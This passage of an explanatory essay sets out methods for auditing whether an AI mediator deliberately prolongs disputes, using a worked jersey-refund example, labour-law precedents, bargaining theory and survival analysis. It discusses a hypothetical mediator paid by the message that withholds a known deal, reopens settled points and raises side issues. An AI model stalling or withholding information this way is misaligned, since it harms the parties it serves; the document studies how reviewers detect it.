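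Panagopoulos and colleagues tested the index on only two transcripts, both interviews of 20 exchanges about a missing hiker, which they assembled from questions and answers written by a language model. One interview was efficient, while in the other the interviewer got stuck on location in exchanges 5–7 and on medical needs in exchanges 13–17. The index flagged both episodes and nothing in the efficient interview. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.45 during the episodes, compared with less than 0.05 in the efficient interview. But the researchers had defined the episodes as consecutive questions on one topic with little gain, which is almost what the index measures. The test shows that the formula behaves as intended on clear cases, but not how it would perform with real people or a mediator who varies the topic.

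The index detects unproductive repetition but doesn't diagnose its cause. Panagopoulos and colleagues compare it to a tachometer, which shows that an engine is running too fast whether the driver or the machinery is at fault. A tenant who keeps dodging a question about unpaid rent will produce a high index, and so will a mediator that ignores his clear answer. A reviewer of a mediation needs to know which happened, and has to read the answers to find out. Panagopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that even repetition by the interviewer may be justified, since forensic interviewers sometimes go over the same ground to extract fine detail. They suggest adjusting the settings for such work, but settings loose enough to allow for a thorough mediator will also let some deliberate delay go undetected.

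The index would need several changes before it could be used on a mediation. The issues in the ledger could serve as topics, with a separate count for each party. The scorer would also need a different definition of gain, because a mediator's question can be useful if it softens a position, even when the mediator learns no new fact. A bigger problem is that the window of three exchanges is too short to catch the mediator's return to the reviews, which came twelve party turns after the parties had settled them. The index could help find questions repeated within a few exchanges, but the ledger is still better for finding reopened points.

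### What labour law makes of the same moves

US labour law has long distinguished hard bargaining from pretence. Employers and unions must negotiate in good faith, and an employer who negotiates with no intention of reaching agreement is guilty of surface bargaining. Since nobody can observe intention directly, the National Labor Relations Board infers it from the employer's conduct as a whole.

The Board's decision in *ACL Corporation d/b/a Atlanta Hilton and Tower* (1984) lists conduct that earlier cases had treated as signs of bad faith, including delaying tactics, unreasonable demands, arbitrary scheduling of meetings and the withdrawal of provisions already agreed. New issues raised late are not on the list, although general accounts of surface bargaining often mention them. At least one labour judge has counted captious questions about a union's proposals among an employer's delaying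 tactics.

The case shows how hard this judgement is. Between May and October 1983, the hotel answered nearly every union proposal by asking for a one-year extension of the existing contract. At one meeting its spokesman rejected all the proposals "categorically" and then talked about the economy for about 45 minutes. An administrative law judge concluded that the hotel had no serious intention of finding common ground. The Board accepted the same undisputed facts but reversed him, deciding that the hotel had engaged in hard bargaining, which is lawful. It found none of the listed signs, and it counted in the hotel's favour that it had attended 13 sessions, agreed in principle to a proposal on sick leave and eventually offered a raise of 20 cents an hour.

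Even a withdrawn agreement may not be enough to show deliberate prolongation without other evidence. In *Caroline Farms*, a company rejected terms it had accepted before a strike. The Board found that this showed a determination to go through the motions, but only in combination with the company's other conduct. A strike can change what a party is willing to accept, much as a new fact can in a mediation.

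Critics of weighing conduct as a whole object that it can condemn a party for a series of acts that are each permissible, and that it gives little guidance on how to behave. The same objection applies to a reviewer who adds up markers. Three markers are not independent evidence if a single fault, such as a poor memory for earlier messages, produced them all.

The law protects a party's right to stand firm, because nobody has to make a concession. A mediator suspected of prolonging a dispute can't use that excuse, because it has no terms of its own to defend. However, raising issues and asking questions are part of its job, so a late question from a mediator is less suspicious in itself than a late demand from a party.

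A mediator also can only prompt a party to withdraw an agreement, so the reviewer has to show that the prompt caused the withdrawal. The mediator may also have seen both sides' private limits, which an employer facing a union normally has not, so the reviewer can ask whether it withheld information that would have ended the dispute.

The biggest difference is that surface bargaining is meant to prevent an agreement, while a mediator paid by the message may be trying to settle every dispute, only later. Attending 13 sessions helped the hotel's case, but the same number might be grounds for a complaint against a mediator that charges by the session.

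### How reliably people and models apply such labels

Nobody has measured how well coders agree on these three markers. The nearest evidence comes from *How to disagree well*, in which De Kock, Stafford and Vlachos (2022) labelled 3,865 messages from 213 disputes between Wikipedia editors by the tactics used. Two of their labels resemble the markers. "Repeated argument" covers restating an earlier argument, perhaps in different words, and another covers off-topic remarks that distract from the main subject. Both describe what the disputants did, since there was no mediator.

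A professional annotator and one of the researchers first labelled small batches separately. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The first batch scored 0.17. After they compared their answers and expanded the definitions, the next two scored 0.50 and 0.55. The better instructions improved agreement a lot, but the two still disagreed a good deal. The professional annotator then labelled the main collection alone, so there is no agreement figure for it.

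Models did worse. The best one predicted exactly the right set of labels for 33% of messages. It was small by current standards, but because the human labels are so uncertain, it would be hard to show that a newer model was right when it disagreed with them.

Imperfect labels can still be useful. When de Kock and colleagues trained a model to recognise the tactics as well as to predict which disputes would need outside help, its prediction score rose from 0.40 to 0.487 (1 is perfect). Labels of that quality might help a reviewer choose which transcripts to read, but they are a poor basis for accusing a particular mediator.

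The three markers may be easier to code than Wikipedia tactics, because the coder can look up in the ledger whether an issue is new or a point is settled. Deciding whether there was a good reason for the move takes more judgement. It makes sense for two coders to do these tasks separately, first marking the moves and then assessing the reasons. Neither should know how the mediator was paid. When judging whether new facts came before the move, they should see the transcript only up to the mediator's message, so that a bad outcome doesn't make a reasonable question look like a ploy.

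Raw agreement will overstate how reliably the coders identify markers, since most messages contain none. Suppose each coder flags 10 of a mediator's 100 messages, but they have only five flagged messages in common. They agree on 90 messages, but would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or about 0.44. Each coder has flagged five messages that the other did not, and the coders should reread these and settle their disagreements before anyone counts the messages against the mediator.

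## Checking whether the mediator held back information that would have settled the dispute

The postage question and the return to the reviews are messages, so a coder can point to them in the transcript. A mediator can also prolong a dispute by withholding information. In the jersey dispute, the mediator had information by turn 10 that the buyer would accept $60 and the seller would pay $80, but the parties did not agree on a refund until turn 40.

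Convergent information is information the mediator holds that would show the parties an agreement is available. Withholding it is a marker, like the three visible moves, but a coder can't find it by reading the joint messages. A mediator leaves many things unsaid in any dispute, and its silence is suspicious only if it had convergent information to share. The coder therefore has to reconstruct what the mediator knew at each turn.

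### Building a knowledge timeline

The coder starts with the private sessions and copies out every statement about what a party would accept, then uses the time stamps to place each statement among the joint messages. If the buyer names her limit at 2.05 p.m., and joint turns 8 and 9 are stamped 2.02 and 2.07, the mediator learned the limit between those two turns.

With an AI mediator, the coder also has to check that the information reached the model. A language model can use only the details of a dispute that the system puts in its input, and an operator may keep private sessions out of the input for joint messages to prevent leaks. The model that wrote to both parties would then have had no access to their limits, even though the operator's servers held them. If one model determines when the mediator speaks and another writes the message, as in Hale and Gratch's system, the coder needs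 to check both models' inputs.

The coder next calculates the zone of possible agreement. When money is the only open issue, this is the most the seller would pay minus the least the buyer would accept, or $80 − $60 = $20. A negative result means the mediator had no overlap to reveal. With several issues open, the coder looks for a package that both parties would prefer to no agreement, and reads any conditions carefully. If the buyer had said she would take $60 "as long as his review comes down", the overlap would have depended on the reviews, which the parties did not settle until turn 14.

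By turn 10, the mediator had both limits and could know that they overlapped. The coder should keep updating the limits after that, because they can change, as the seller's did when he agreed to pay the postage. Mediators may also change limits on purpose. In *Mediation Design*, Gottardi and Mezzetti study a mediator who gives a buyer and a seller "reality checks" that affect what each thinks the deal is worth. People also aren't very consistent about what they want. Hale and Gratch asked participants to rank their priorities before and after the dispute, and the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.58. A limit stated 30 turns ago is therefore weaker evidence of an overlap than one the party has just repeated.

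### Chances to signal a deal

The last step is to list the mediator's later chances to signal that a deal was available. Telling the seller that the buyer would accept $60 would breach the buyer's confidence and probably cost her money, since the seller would have no reason to offer more. But a mediator can use the information without disclosing it.

One way is for the mediator to propose a price itself. At turn 10, the midpoint of the public offers is $70, which lies inside the private overlap, so the mediator could have suggested $70 and justified it from those offers alone. It would have to be more careful with the private figures, because if the parties know that it always proposes the midpoint of their private limits, a seller who named $80 and hears $70 can work out that the buyer named $60.

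Another way is to ask each side in private whether it would accept $70 if the other side did. Each side tells only the mediator that it accepts, so it loses nothing if the other refuses. If both accept, the mediator brings them together and announces the deal. John Dunlop, a veteran mediator and former US Secretary of Labor, described this method, and *Mediation in reputational bargaining* (Fanning, 2019) takes it as a starting point.

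The weakest signal is a mediator's hint that the parties are closer than they think. Such hints are hard to code because mediators also give them with little basis. James Coben, a law professor and mediator, writes that a mediator in an early private session may exaggerate progress to encourage a party to press on. An unfounded hint may therefore itself be a way to keep people talking, but a hint should count as a signal here only if the timeline shows that the mediator had grounds for it.

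In the example, the mediator never uses any of these methods:

| After turn | What the mediator knows | Overlap on the refund | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Both limits; reviews and apology still open | $20 | Gives no signal |
| 16 | Only the refund is open | $20 | Gives no signal |
| 18 | No change | $20 | Raises return postage |
| 24 | Seller will pay postage, so can refund at most $72 | $12 | Gives no signal |
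| 26 | No change | $12 | Returns to the reviews |
| 32 | Reviews settled again | $12 | Gives no signal |
| 36 | Buyer asks $85, seller offers $55 | $12 | Gives no signal |

The mediator's silence after turn 10 is easy to defend, because a mediator could reasonably deal with the reviews and the apology first. Its messages after turns 18 and 26 are harder to explain, because both were about other subjects when the refund was the only open issue.

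Thirty party turns passed between turn 10 and the agreement. That is an upper limit on the delay that withholding could have caused, not a measure of the excess duration. The parties spent turns 11 to 16 settling the reviews and the apology, which they might have had to do anyway. Of the remaining 24 turns, 12 were spent on postage and the reopened reviews, which the coder has already recorded under other markers. A proposal after turn 16 would not have ended the dispute immediately, because the parties would have needed time to consider it and one of them might have refused at first in the hope of better terms. People who hide their limits from each other often bargain slowly even with an honest mediator, so the reviewer still needs an estimate of how long this dispute had to last.

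### When silence reflects a lack of skill

A mediator can have information that could help settle the dispute and fail to use it without meaning to prolong the dispute. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the mediators could see how each party had divided 100 points among the issues. The AI buyer always put 57 points on getting a refund, 16 on having the seller's review removed, 14 on keeping its own review up and 13 on an apology. The human sellers chose how to divide their own points.

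Hale and Gratch measure how much the parties could gain by trading one issue for another with a score called integrative potential:

Integrative potential = 1 − (*b* · *s*) / (|*b*| |*s*|)

Here *b* and *s* list the buyer's and seller's points for each issue. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the parties spread their points in the same proportions and 0 when they care about entirely different issues. The average seller put about 39 points on avoiding a refund and 30 on getting the buyer's review removed. With those preferences, the integrative potential is only about 0.08, because the refund matters most to both sides. If a seller instead put 80 points on the buyer's review, 10 on the refund and 5 on each of the other two issues, the score would be about 0.64. The obvious trade, a full refund for removing the review, would give the buyer 57 points and the seller 80.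 With no refund and the review left up, those two issues would give the buyer 14 points and the seller 10.

The scoring rules show whether a zone of possible agreement exists, which integrative potential doesn't. If either side walked away, both scored zero and neither earned a bonus. On points alone, any deal that gave each side something was better than no deal, and a mediator who could see the points could nearly always have found one. Even so, 55 of the 105 mediated disputes ended with somebody walking away.

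Points don't measure pride or anger. In one exchange that Hale and Gratch print, a human mediator suggested a refund in return for the jersey, and the seller said he would "absolutely" agree. The buyer accepted but also wanted the seller's review removed. The seller then said he didn't negotiate with customers like this one, and the buyer walked away. The mediator had found a promising deal and proposed it, but the two sides still didn't settle.

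Failure rates did not differ significantly among disputes mediated by the AI, by novices or by no one (*p* = 0.53). The AI proposed trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the novices, although both could see the same points.

It is much more likely that the novices didn't know how to turn two lists of points into an offer than that they were holding back, although this marker alone suggests they were. They earned a bigger bonus for a better deal, so missing a good trade could lower their own pay. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found differences among novices. In 98 disputes with human mediators, the parties did better when the mediator behaved more as a language model would have. This is only a correlation, but it fits the same explanation.

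The rate of suggestions is also a rough guide to how much the parties learned. A language model coded the suggestions, and Hale and Gratch's examples of human trade-off suggestions include a remark that "something else will have to be given up" if no refund is possible, which doesn't tell anyone what to trade. The AI's examples named terms, such as a full refund for the returned jersey with the buyer paying for shipping. A reviewer should therefore check whether a suggestion contained terms and whether they fell inside the overlap. Specific suggestions may have helped in this experiment. In disputes with high integrative potential, sellers scored more points with the AI than with a novice, although the difference in the parties' combined score fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.056).

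Mediators also disagree about whether to propose terms at all. Evaluative mediators suggest solutions, while facilitative mediators focus on helping the parties communicate. Hale and Gratch think language models may naturally lean towards the evaluative style. If an operator has told its model to be facilitative, a model that proposes nothing is just following instructions, and the coder should look for conditional questions and hints instead. That explanation fails if the mediator freely proposes terms on other issues but never on the one where it knows of an overlap.

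### When honest mediators should keep quiet

An honest mediator may have good reasons to withhold information even when it is sure of an overlap. The simplest is a promise of confidentiality, which fully excuses the mediator for not repeating the buyer's $60 to the seller. It does not excuse the mediator for failing to suggest a figure that the public offers would justify.

The mediator also has to consider how the parties will behave if they expect it to use what they say. Suppose they know it will propose the midpoint of their stated limits. If the buyer truthfully says he would pay $80, the seller gets $70 by admitting she would take $60, but $77.50 by claiming she needs $75. If the buyer also exaggerates and says he can pay only $65, the stated limits no longer overlap and the mediator finds no deal. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, present a model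 in which this incentive to lie cancels any benefit from a mediator, so the parties could reach any outcome they could reach through the mediator by talking directly.

Exaggeration is less of a problem for the reviewer than for the mediator, because parties usually gain by seeming tougher than they are, so their stated limits tend to understate the overlap. If the stated limits overlap anyway, as in the jersey dispute, the range of deals both would really have accepted is probably at least as wide. If they don't, the mediator may have had no deal to reveal, even if there was one both parties would really have accepted.

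### Hiding which side is weaker

A mediator can sometimes prevent a breakdown by withholding information. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two sides that dispute something of fixed value and would destroy part of it by fighting. Each side is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. The mediator hears one private report from each side, makes one proposal, and can't enforce it.

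Suppose the prize is worth $100, a fight would reduce it to $80, and each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. Two equally strong sides would get $40 each from a fight, but a strong side would get $64 against a weak one. A strong side would therefore accept an even split of the $100 if it knew its opponent was strong, but not if it knew its opponent was weak.

The mediator does best by leaving a strong side unsure of its opponent's strength. In the model's solution for these numbers, when one side is strong and the other is weak, the mediator proposes $64 for the strong side 69% of the time and an even split of $50 each the other 31%. When both are strong, it proposes an even split 43% of the time and otherwise gives up, which leads to a fight. A strong side that hears a proposal of $50 sees a 42% chance that its opponent is weak. At those odds it also expects $50 from fighting, so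 it is just willing to accept. The risk that the mediator will give up discourages weak sides from pretending to be strong.

This result could excuse a mediator for concealing that one side has a weak case, or for ending the talks without a proposal, but not for waiting when it knows of an acceptable deal. Mediation in the model takes a single round, so nobody gains from waiting, and the mediator keeps the parties honest by being ready to quit. The model also assumes that the mediator is unbiased and wants only to prevent a fight, which a reviewer investigating prolongation can't take for granted.

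The kind of secret matters too. In Hörner and colleagues' model, the secret affects how both sides would do in a fight, just as evidence about what the seller had advertised might affect both parties' chances in court. They point out that Fey and Ramsay, who found no benefit from mediation, assumed that each side's secret was its own cost of fighting. The smallest refund a buyer would privately accept is closer to Fey and Ramsay's case.

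### Staying silent to keep the parties honest

Fanning's model offers a better defence of delay. Two bargainers divide a dollar with no deadline, and both lose by waiting. Either may be inflexible, meaning it will never accept less than a fixed demand. Flexible bargainers pretend to be inflexible and hope the other side gives in first. They don't admit the pretence, because whoever does must concede immediately.

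Dunlop's method fails in this situation if the mediator always announces a deal as soon as both sides accept. A flexible party that accepts and then hears nothing knows that its opponent didn't accept and is probably inflexible, so it gives in. The opponent can foresee this, so it does better by refusing the compromise and waiting. The method can work if the mediator sometimes stays silent even when both sides have accepted, because silence then no longer proves that the other side refused. The published version, *Mediation in Reputational Bargaining* (2021), keeps this result.

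The mediator may often need to stay silent. In one of Fanning's examples, each side demands 75 cents of the dollar. If a quarter of bargainers are inflexible, the mediator can announce at most 79% of the deals that both sides accept. A flexible bargainer then expects 40 cents, compared with 25 cents without a mediator. If half are inflexible, the mediator can announce only 38% of such deals, and a flexible bargainer expects 30 cents.

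A single unexplained silence is therefore compatible with honest mediation only if the mediator committed in advance to how often it would stay silent and the parties knew that rate. They have to know it because it works by changing what they tell the mediator. The rate also can't depend on what the mediator would earn from delay, and in the model the mediator earns no fee. A mediator that decides whether to reveal the deal only after hearing both limits doesn't meet these conditions.

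In other models, the mediator can help without such silence. Fanning describes earlier work by Jarque and colleagues (2003) in which the parties have private limits, like the jersey buyer and seller. A mediator that announces a compromise as soon as both accept it can produce better outcomes than a contest of waiting, because it finds deals the parties would have missed. If buyers always offer $1 and sellers always demand $4, a buyer who would pay $3 and a seller who would take $2 never agree, though both would accept $2.50. Fanning cautions that the parties might have found a compromise without the mediator, so the benefit is uncertain.

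Whether a mediator's silence is justified also depends on how reliable its information is. In a model by Basak (2019), which Fanning also describes, the mediator has independent evidence about whether a party is committed to its demand. Revealing perfect evidence makes bargaining efficient, but revealing moderately good evidence can leave the parties worse off. An AI mediator that only suspects from a party's tone that the party will give way has a better reason to stay silent than one that has heard overlapping figures from the two sides.

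The most difficult result for a reviewer comes from *Optimal Dynamic Mediation* (Fanning, 2023). The best mediator in that model collects private information immediately and then waits before suggesting an agreement, much as the mediator in the jersey dispute did. But it schedules deals between two flexible parties early and at first delays those that involve an inflexible one. Each party in the jersey dispute had privately told the mediator that it could move $40 from its public position, so the model's mediator would tend to schedule a deal like theirs early.

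The 2019 version of Fanning's paper also suggests that mediators shouldn't have incentives to reach early agreements, and that this may help explain why they usually charge by the hour. An operator that charges by the message could make the same argument. It would then need to show that its mediator followed a rule about when to stay silent. It would also need to show that the parties knew the rule before they disclosed their limits, because a rule they didn't know about could not have made them more honest.

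## Estimating how long the dispute needed to last

The jersey dispute took 40 party turns. Its excess duration is 40 − *N*, where *N* is the number of turns it needed. But "needed" can be defined in several ways, which give very different values of *N* for the same transcript.

### Four meanings of "needed"

The lowest estimate assumes a mediator that knows everything, including what each party would accept. It could open with a complete package: a $70 refund, postage paid by the seller, both reviews taken down on the same day and no apology. Each party would need one turn to accept, so *N* would be 2. No real mediator could do this, and a reviewer who used 2 as the standard would find excess turns in every dispute.

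A fairer estimate is the number of turns a competent mediator would need with the information this one had. The jersey mediator knew both limits by turn 10, and the parties had dealt with the reviews and the apology by turn 16. If the mediator had then suggested $70 and each party had accepted in one reply, the dispute would have ended at turn 18. If the parties had also needed six turns for the postage, it would have ended at turn 24.

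People may also need time to accept terms that a mediator has already found. A buyer who is asking for $100 may feel cheated by an offer of $70 a few messages later, even if it is reasonable. After turn 16, the parties spent 12 turns on the refund (17–18, 25–26 and 33–40). If they needed all 12, *N* is at least 28, or 34 counting the turns on postage.

The estimate is highest when the goal is a settlement that lasts. If the second discussion of the reviews kept the settlement from collapsing later, the dispute needed all 40 turns. It needed more than 40 if the seller refused to pay after settling.

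Showing that the mediator caused the delay requires comparing that mediator with a competent one. The relevant *N* therefore allows for what a competent mediator could have known and how long these parties would have taken to accept a settlement. Both are uncertain, and bargaining theory helps explain why.

### Why honest bargaining can take time

In theory, bargainers who know everything about each other have no reason to wait. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) describes two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum. If both lose a share of their potential gain by waiting, and each knows the other's limit, they agree on the first offer, as Cramton explains in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992).

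Suppose the parties in the jersey dispute knew each other's limits, $60 for the buyer and $80 for the seller, and each turn of delay cost them 5% of their gain. If the buyer moved first, she would ask for a refund of $70.26, which is $9.74 below the seller's limit. He could refuse and offer $69.74, but the delay would cancel out what he saved, so he would accept her offer and the dispute would end in two turns.

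Even with full information, this answer depends on the details. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) find that a negotiation can have several solutions when the parties' behavior during the disagreement affects their payoffs while it lasts. The tenant who lives rent-free while the talks continue is in this situation.

Private limits give the parties a reason to wait. Each side gains by exaggerating its limit, so neither has much reason to believe what the other says about it. Admati and Perry's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1987) shows how a party can convey its limit credibly by waiting. A party with a lot to gain from a deal loses more by delay, so a long wait is evidence that the party has little to gain.

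Suppose a customer has a claim against a shop and would accept any payment. Ending the dispute is worth either $100 or $60 to the shop, and only the shop knows which. If the customer also knew, the two would split the benefit equally, so the shop would pay $50 or $30. She asks for $50. The shop replies that it can only justify $30, but it would say this whether the benefit was $100 or $60. As before, each turn of delay reduces the benefit by 5%.

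| What the shop does | Gain if settling is worth $100 | Gain if settling is worth $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $50 at once | $50.00 | $10.00 |
| Waits 6 turns, then pays $30 | $51.46 | $22.05 |
| Waits 7 turns, then pays $30 | $48.88 | $20.95 |

A shop with a $100 limit would wait six turns to save $20, but not seven. A shop with a $60 limit would rather wait seven turns than pay $50. So after seven turns, the customer can believe that $30 is a fair offer, and she accepts it. A mediator couldn't have saved the time by asking the shop for its limit in private, because a shop with a $100 limit would also have said $60 if it expected to benefit.

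Cramton gives a formula for cases where the limit could be anywhere in a range:

Wait = (*δ*/*r*) × ln(*G*/*g*)

*δ* is the share of the benefit that survives one turn's delay (0.95), and *r* is the matching rate of loss (about 0.051). *G* is the total benefit the customer and the shop would share if the shop were only just willing to accept her first offer, and *g* is the total benefit they would actually share. If *G* is $100, the shop waits about nine turns when *g* is $60 and about 22 when *g* is $30. An honest dispute can therefore take longer when there is less to gain from a deal.

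### How far the theory excuses a slow mediator

Bargainers in these models can wait without exchanging messages. In Cramton's model, where neither side knows the other's limit, both stay silent at first, the one with more to gain eventually makes an offer, and they agree after at most two offers. This explains slow replies better than it explains a long transcript. If a mediator fills the wait with questions and charges for each one, the parties' need for time doesn't explain the questions.

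Also, a long wait is convincing only if the customer can't contact the shop until it is over. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere point out in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2000) that once she sees the shop choose a long wait, both would do better to settle immediately. On a chat platform, she can contact the shop during the wait. In models where offers come at fixed intervals, the parties may still need several offers, but the delay shrinks towards zero as the intervals get shorter.

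The way the parties pay for delay matters too. Suppose the shop loses nothing by waiting except a fee of $1 per turn. After 20 turns, the fees cancel out the $20 that a $100 shop would save by pretending. But they also cancel out everything a $60 shop saved by waiting, so nobody can tell from the wait which kind of shop it is. Ausubel and colleagues describe a model by Perry with fixed costs like this, in which the parties either settle in the first round or never do. An operator that charges the parties by the message therefore can't argue that its fee gave them a way to prove their limits.

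Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that if a buyer and a seller can't be sure a deal is possible, no voluntary bargaining procedure will produce every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. This is true even when each side reports its limit to a mediator in confidence.

If each party in the jersey dispute thinks the other's limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best procedure completes a deal only when the overlap is at least $25, so it would miss the $20 overlap here. On average, it captures 84% of the possible gains. To complete every possible deal, someone would have to contribute at least $16.67 per dispute. The procedure also requires the parties to walk away from some deals that both know are available. Real parties would probably keep talking, and Ausubel and colleagues note that the loss can come from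 delay instead of failure to reach a deal.

The theorem has exceptions. If both sides know that any price between $60 and $80 suits them both, a mediator can propose $70. Garratt and Pycia find in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that private information need not prevent an efficient deal if the parties dislike risk enough.

An overlap between the parties' limits doesn't by itself prove that a dispute should have ended at once. But the theory doesn't show that any particular turn was necessary either, since Cramton describes his solution as only one of a continuum of solutions. The theory is also a weaker excuse for delay than usual in the jersey dispute, because both parties had told the mediator limits that overlapped.

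Evidence from strikes gives the theory some support. In a documentary about the 1984 talks between General Motors and its Canadian workers, a union leader says that after a month he might believe the company's offer was its last, but not after five days. Ausubel and colleagues report that US strikes last about 40 days on average. They also cite Tracy's finding that strikes were longer at companies with more volatile share prices, which he used as a sign of uncertainty about what a company could afford. If waiting shows that a company can't pay more, longer strikes should also end in lower wages. One study found that wages were 3% lower for every 100 days a strike lasted, and another found no significant relationship.

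### When more time leads to a better agreement

Diplomats may also wait because the parties are not ready. Zartman (2007), in *Ripeness revisited*, argues that a conflict is ripe for negotiation when both sides see themselves in a painful deadlock, called a mutually hurting stalemate, and can see a way out. The pain has to continue during the talks, and the parties have to turn the way out into terms that attract them both. A later version, readiness theory, concerns each side's motivation to end the conflict and its optimism about the talks, according to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on development and conflict.

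Some critics call ripeness theory tautological. Others, using the Northern Ireland peace process as a test, argue that it can't predict when a conflict will be ripe because it depends on perceptions that are hard to observe. For the same reason, an operator accused of delay could always claim that the parties weren't ready until they settled. A reviewer should ask for evidence from before the settlement. If a party wrote at turn 12 that it would rather lose the money than back down, and softened at turn 30 after losing a witness, the operator's claim is somewhat plausible. In the jersey dispute, both parties had privately moved $40 from their public positions by turn 10, so they seem to have been ready early.

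Hurrying parties who need time might do harm. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), which combines the results of earlier studies, found that high time pressure made concessions and agreements more likely. The effect on negotiators' strategy was stronger in simple negotiations than in complex ones, and weaker against an inflexible opponent. *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations* (Carnevale and Lawler, 1986), which reports a laboratory experiment, found that high time pressure led to failed negotiations and poor deals only when the negotiators were self-interested, as parties to a dispute often are.

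Neither result shows whether hurried agreements last. Pinfari's doctoral thesis, *Time to agree* (2010), criticises mediators for using deadlines with little attention to whether the agreements will last. *Time to Agree* (Pinfari, 2011) compares 68 negotiation episodes in territorial conflicts after the Cold War. Pinfari uses fuzzy-set analysis, rating how fully each case has features such as high time pressure and looking for combinations of features that occur with a particular outcome.

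Pinfari also looked more closely at the peace processes in Bougainville and Casamance and the talks at Dayton and Camp David. He found that low time pressure could make agreements more durable in some conditions, because rebel groups had time to agree among themselves before the official talks. In proximity talks, where a mediator carries messages between nearby delegations that don't meet, time pressure worked only on narrowly defined deadlocks.

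Peace talks are very different from a quarrel over a jersey, so this is an analogy at best. It suggests that a reviewer should allow more time when a party has to consult other people, such as company managers or family members. The parties in the jersey dispute had nobody to consult, and after turn 16 they had only one narrow deadlock left.

### Comparison with similar disputes

The easiest way to estimate *N* is to look at how long similar disputes took. The disputes chosen for comparison are the reference class. A narrow class, such as refund disputes under $200 with hostile reviews on both sides, may contain only a few cases. A broad class will have plenty, but many will be easier or harder than the one under review.

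The reviewer should choose the comparison class before looking at any durations, using only features that were present before the mediator first spoke. The jersey dispute ended with four issues, but the mediator added one of them, the question of postage. Four-issue disputes probably take longer than three-issue ones, so comparing the jersey dispute with them would partly excuse the delay that the added question caused.

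An honest mediator can look slow because of how cases are selected. People complain about long disputes, and the longest of 20 disputes will be well above average even if nobody prolonged it. Some mediators also receive harder cases. For example, the human mediator who takes over when the chatbot Molly fails will have longer cases than the ones Molly settles. Comparing whole caseloads can reduce this problem if the services receive similar disputes.

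Estimating the necessary length from unusually hard disputes can also hide delay. Yun and colleagues used only scenarios that had ended in impasse without a mediator. These are good for testing a mediator's skill, but the number of turns they take would be far too generous a standard for an ordinary refund dispute.

The hardest problem to fix is that the baseline may include deliberate delay. Suppose a certain type of dispute needs 25 turns, and every mediator on a platform stretches it to 35. A reviewer who uses the platform's average will set *N* at 35 and find no excess. Records from human mediators who charge by the hour aren't neutral either. Flat-fee services are a better source, but their mediators may settle for quick, poor agreements. A reviewer can at least check whether baselines from differently paid mediators agree. Replaying the dispute with another mediator avoids the search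 for similar cases, although that mediator may prolong the dispute in the same way.

### Why abandoned disputes have to stay in the sample

Some disputes in any reference class will have no settlement date. Leaving them out would have meant discarding more than half of the disputes in Hale and Gratch's experiment. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can include disputes without a settlement date.

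The method follows the disputes still open at each turn. The hazard is the chance that a dispute settles at a given turn if it has not settled before. If a record stops before the dispute settles, for instance because the operator exported its data mid-dispute, the dispute is censored. Nobody knows when it would have settled, but it was still open at its last recorded turn.

Here are ten invented disputes similar to the one over the jersey. Six settled, and the records of the other four stop early.

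| Turn | What happens | Disputes open just before | Hazard of settlement | Estimated share still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | One settles | 10 | 1/10 | 90% |
| 18 | One settles | 9 | 1/9 | 80% |
| 20 | One record stops | 8 | 0 | 80% |
| 22 | One settles | 7 | 1/7 | 69% |
| 24 | One record stops | 6 | 0 | 69% |
| 26 | One settles | 5 | 1/5 | 55% |
| 30 | One record stops | 4 | 0 | 55% |
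| 34 | One settles | 3 | 1/3 | 37% |
| 38 | One record stops | 2 | 0 | 37% |
| 44 | One settles | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Each figure in the last column is the previous figure multiplied by the share of open disputes that did not settle at that turn. At turn 22, for example, six of the seven open disputes did not settle, so the figure is 80% × 6/7, or about 69%. This is called the Kaplan–Meier method.

The estimated share first falls below half at turn 34, so the median duration is 34 turns. If the reviewer had dropped the four incomplete disputes, the median of the other six would have been 24, and the jersey dispute's apparent excess would have risen from 6 turns to 16. Dropping incomplete disputes usually shortens the estimate because longer disputes are more likely to be cut off.

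The table also shows that 40 turns may not be unusual, since an estimated 37% of similar disputes would still have been unsettled at that point. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only ten disputes.

The calculation assumes the censored disputes would have settled at the same rate as the others. This is reasonable if the records stopped because of an export date, but much less so if the parties walked away, since they may have had no zone of possible agreement. In that case, a reviewer should treat walking away as a second way for a dispute to end and count settlements as a share of all disputes. If the four censored disputes had been walk-aways, the share settled by turn 34 would be 50%, compared with the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 63%. The reviewer should also check whether one mediator's disputes end in walk-aways unusually often, because parties may give up on a mediator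 that wastes their time.

A settlement rate that falls as disputes go on doesn't show that the mediator has started to stall. Ausubel and colleagues report the same tendency in strikes. The easy disputes settle first, so the ones that remain at turn 30 are harder on average, even if no individual dispute has become harder. *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson, 1989) compares several theories of bargaining with strike durations and settlement rates in Canada and the United States. Ausubel and colleagues note that such comparisons are difficult because researchers can seldom observe the parties' private information, even afterwards. A reviewer who has the transcripts of the private sessions can see more of that information.

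### Experts who don't know the ending

Experienced mediators can also estimate *N* directly from the transcript, as long as they don't know how the dispute ended. Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. Someone who knows that the jersey parties settled for $70 will probably think it obvious that the mediator should have suggested $70 at turn 10, even though the buyer still wanted an apology then and the seller was refusing to give one. Knowing the duration can also distort the estimate in the mediator's favour, because someone who knows that a dispute took 40 turns may assume it had to take about that long.

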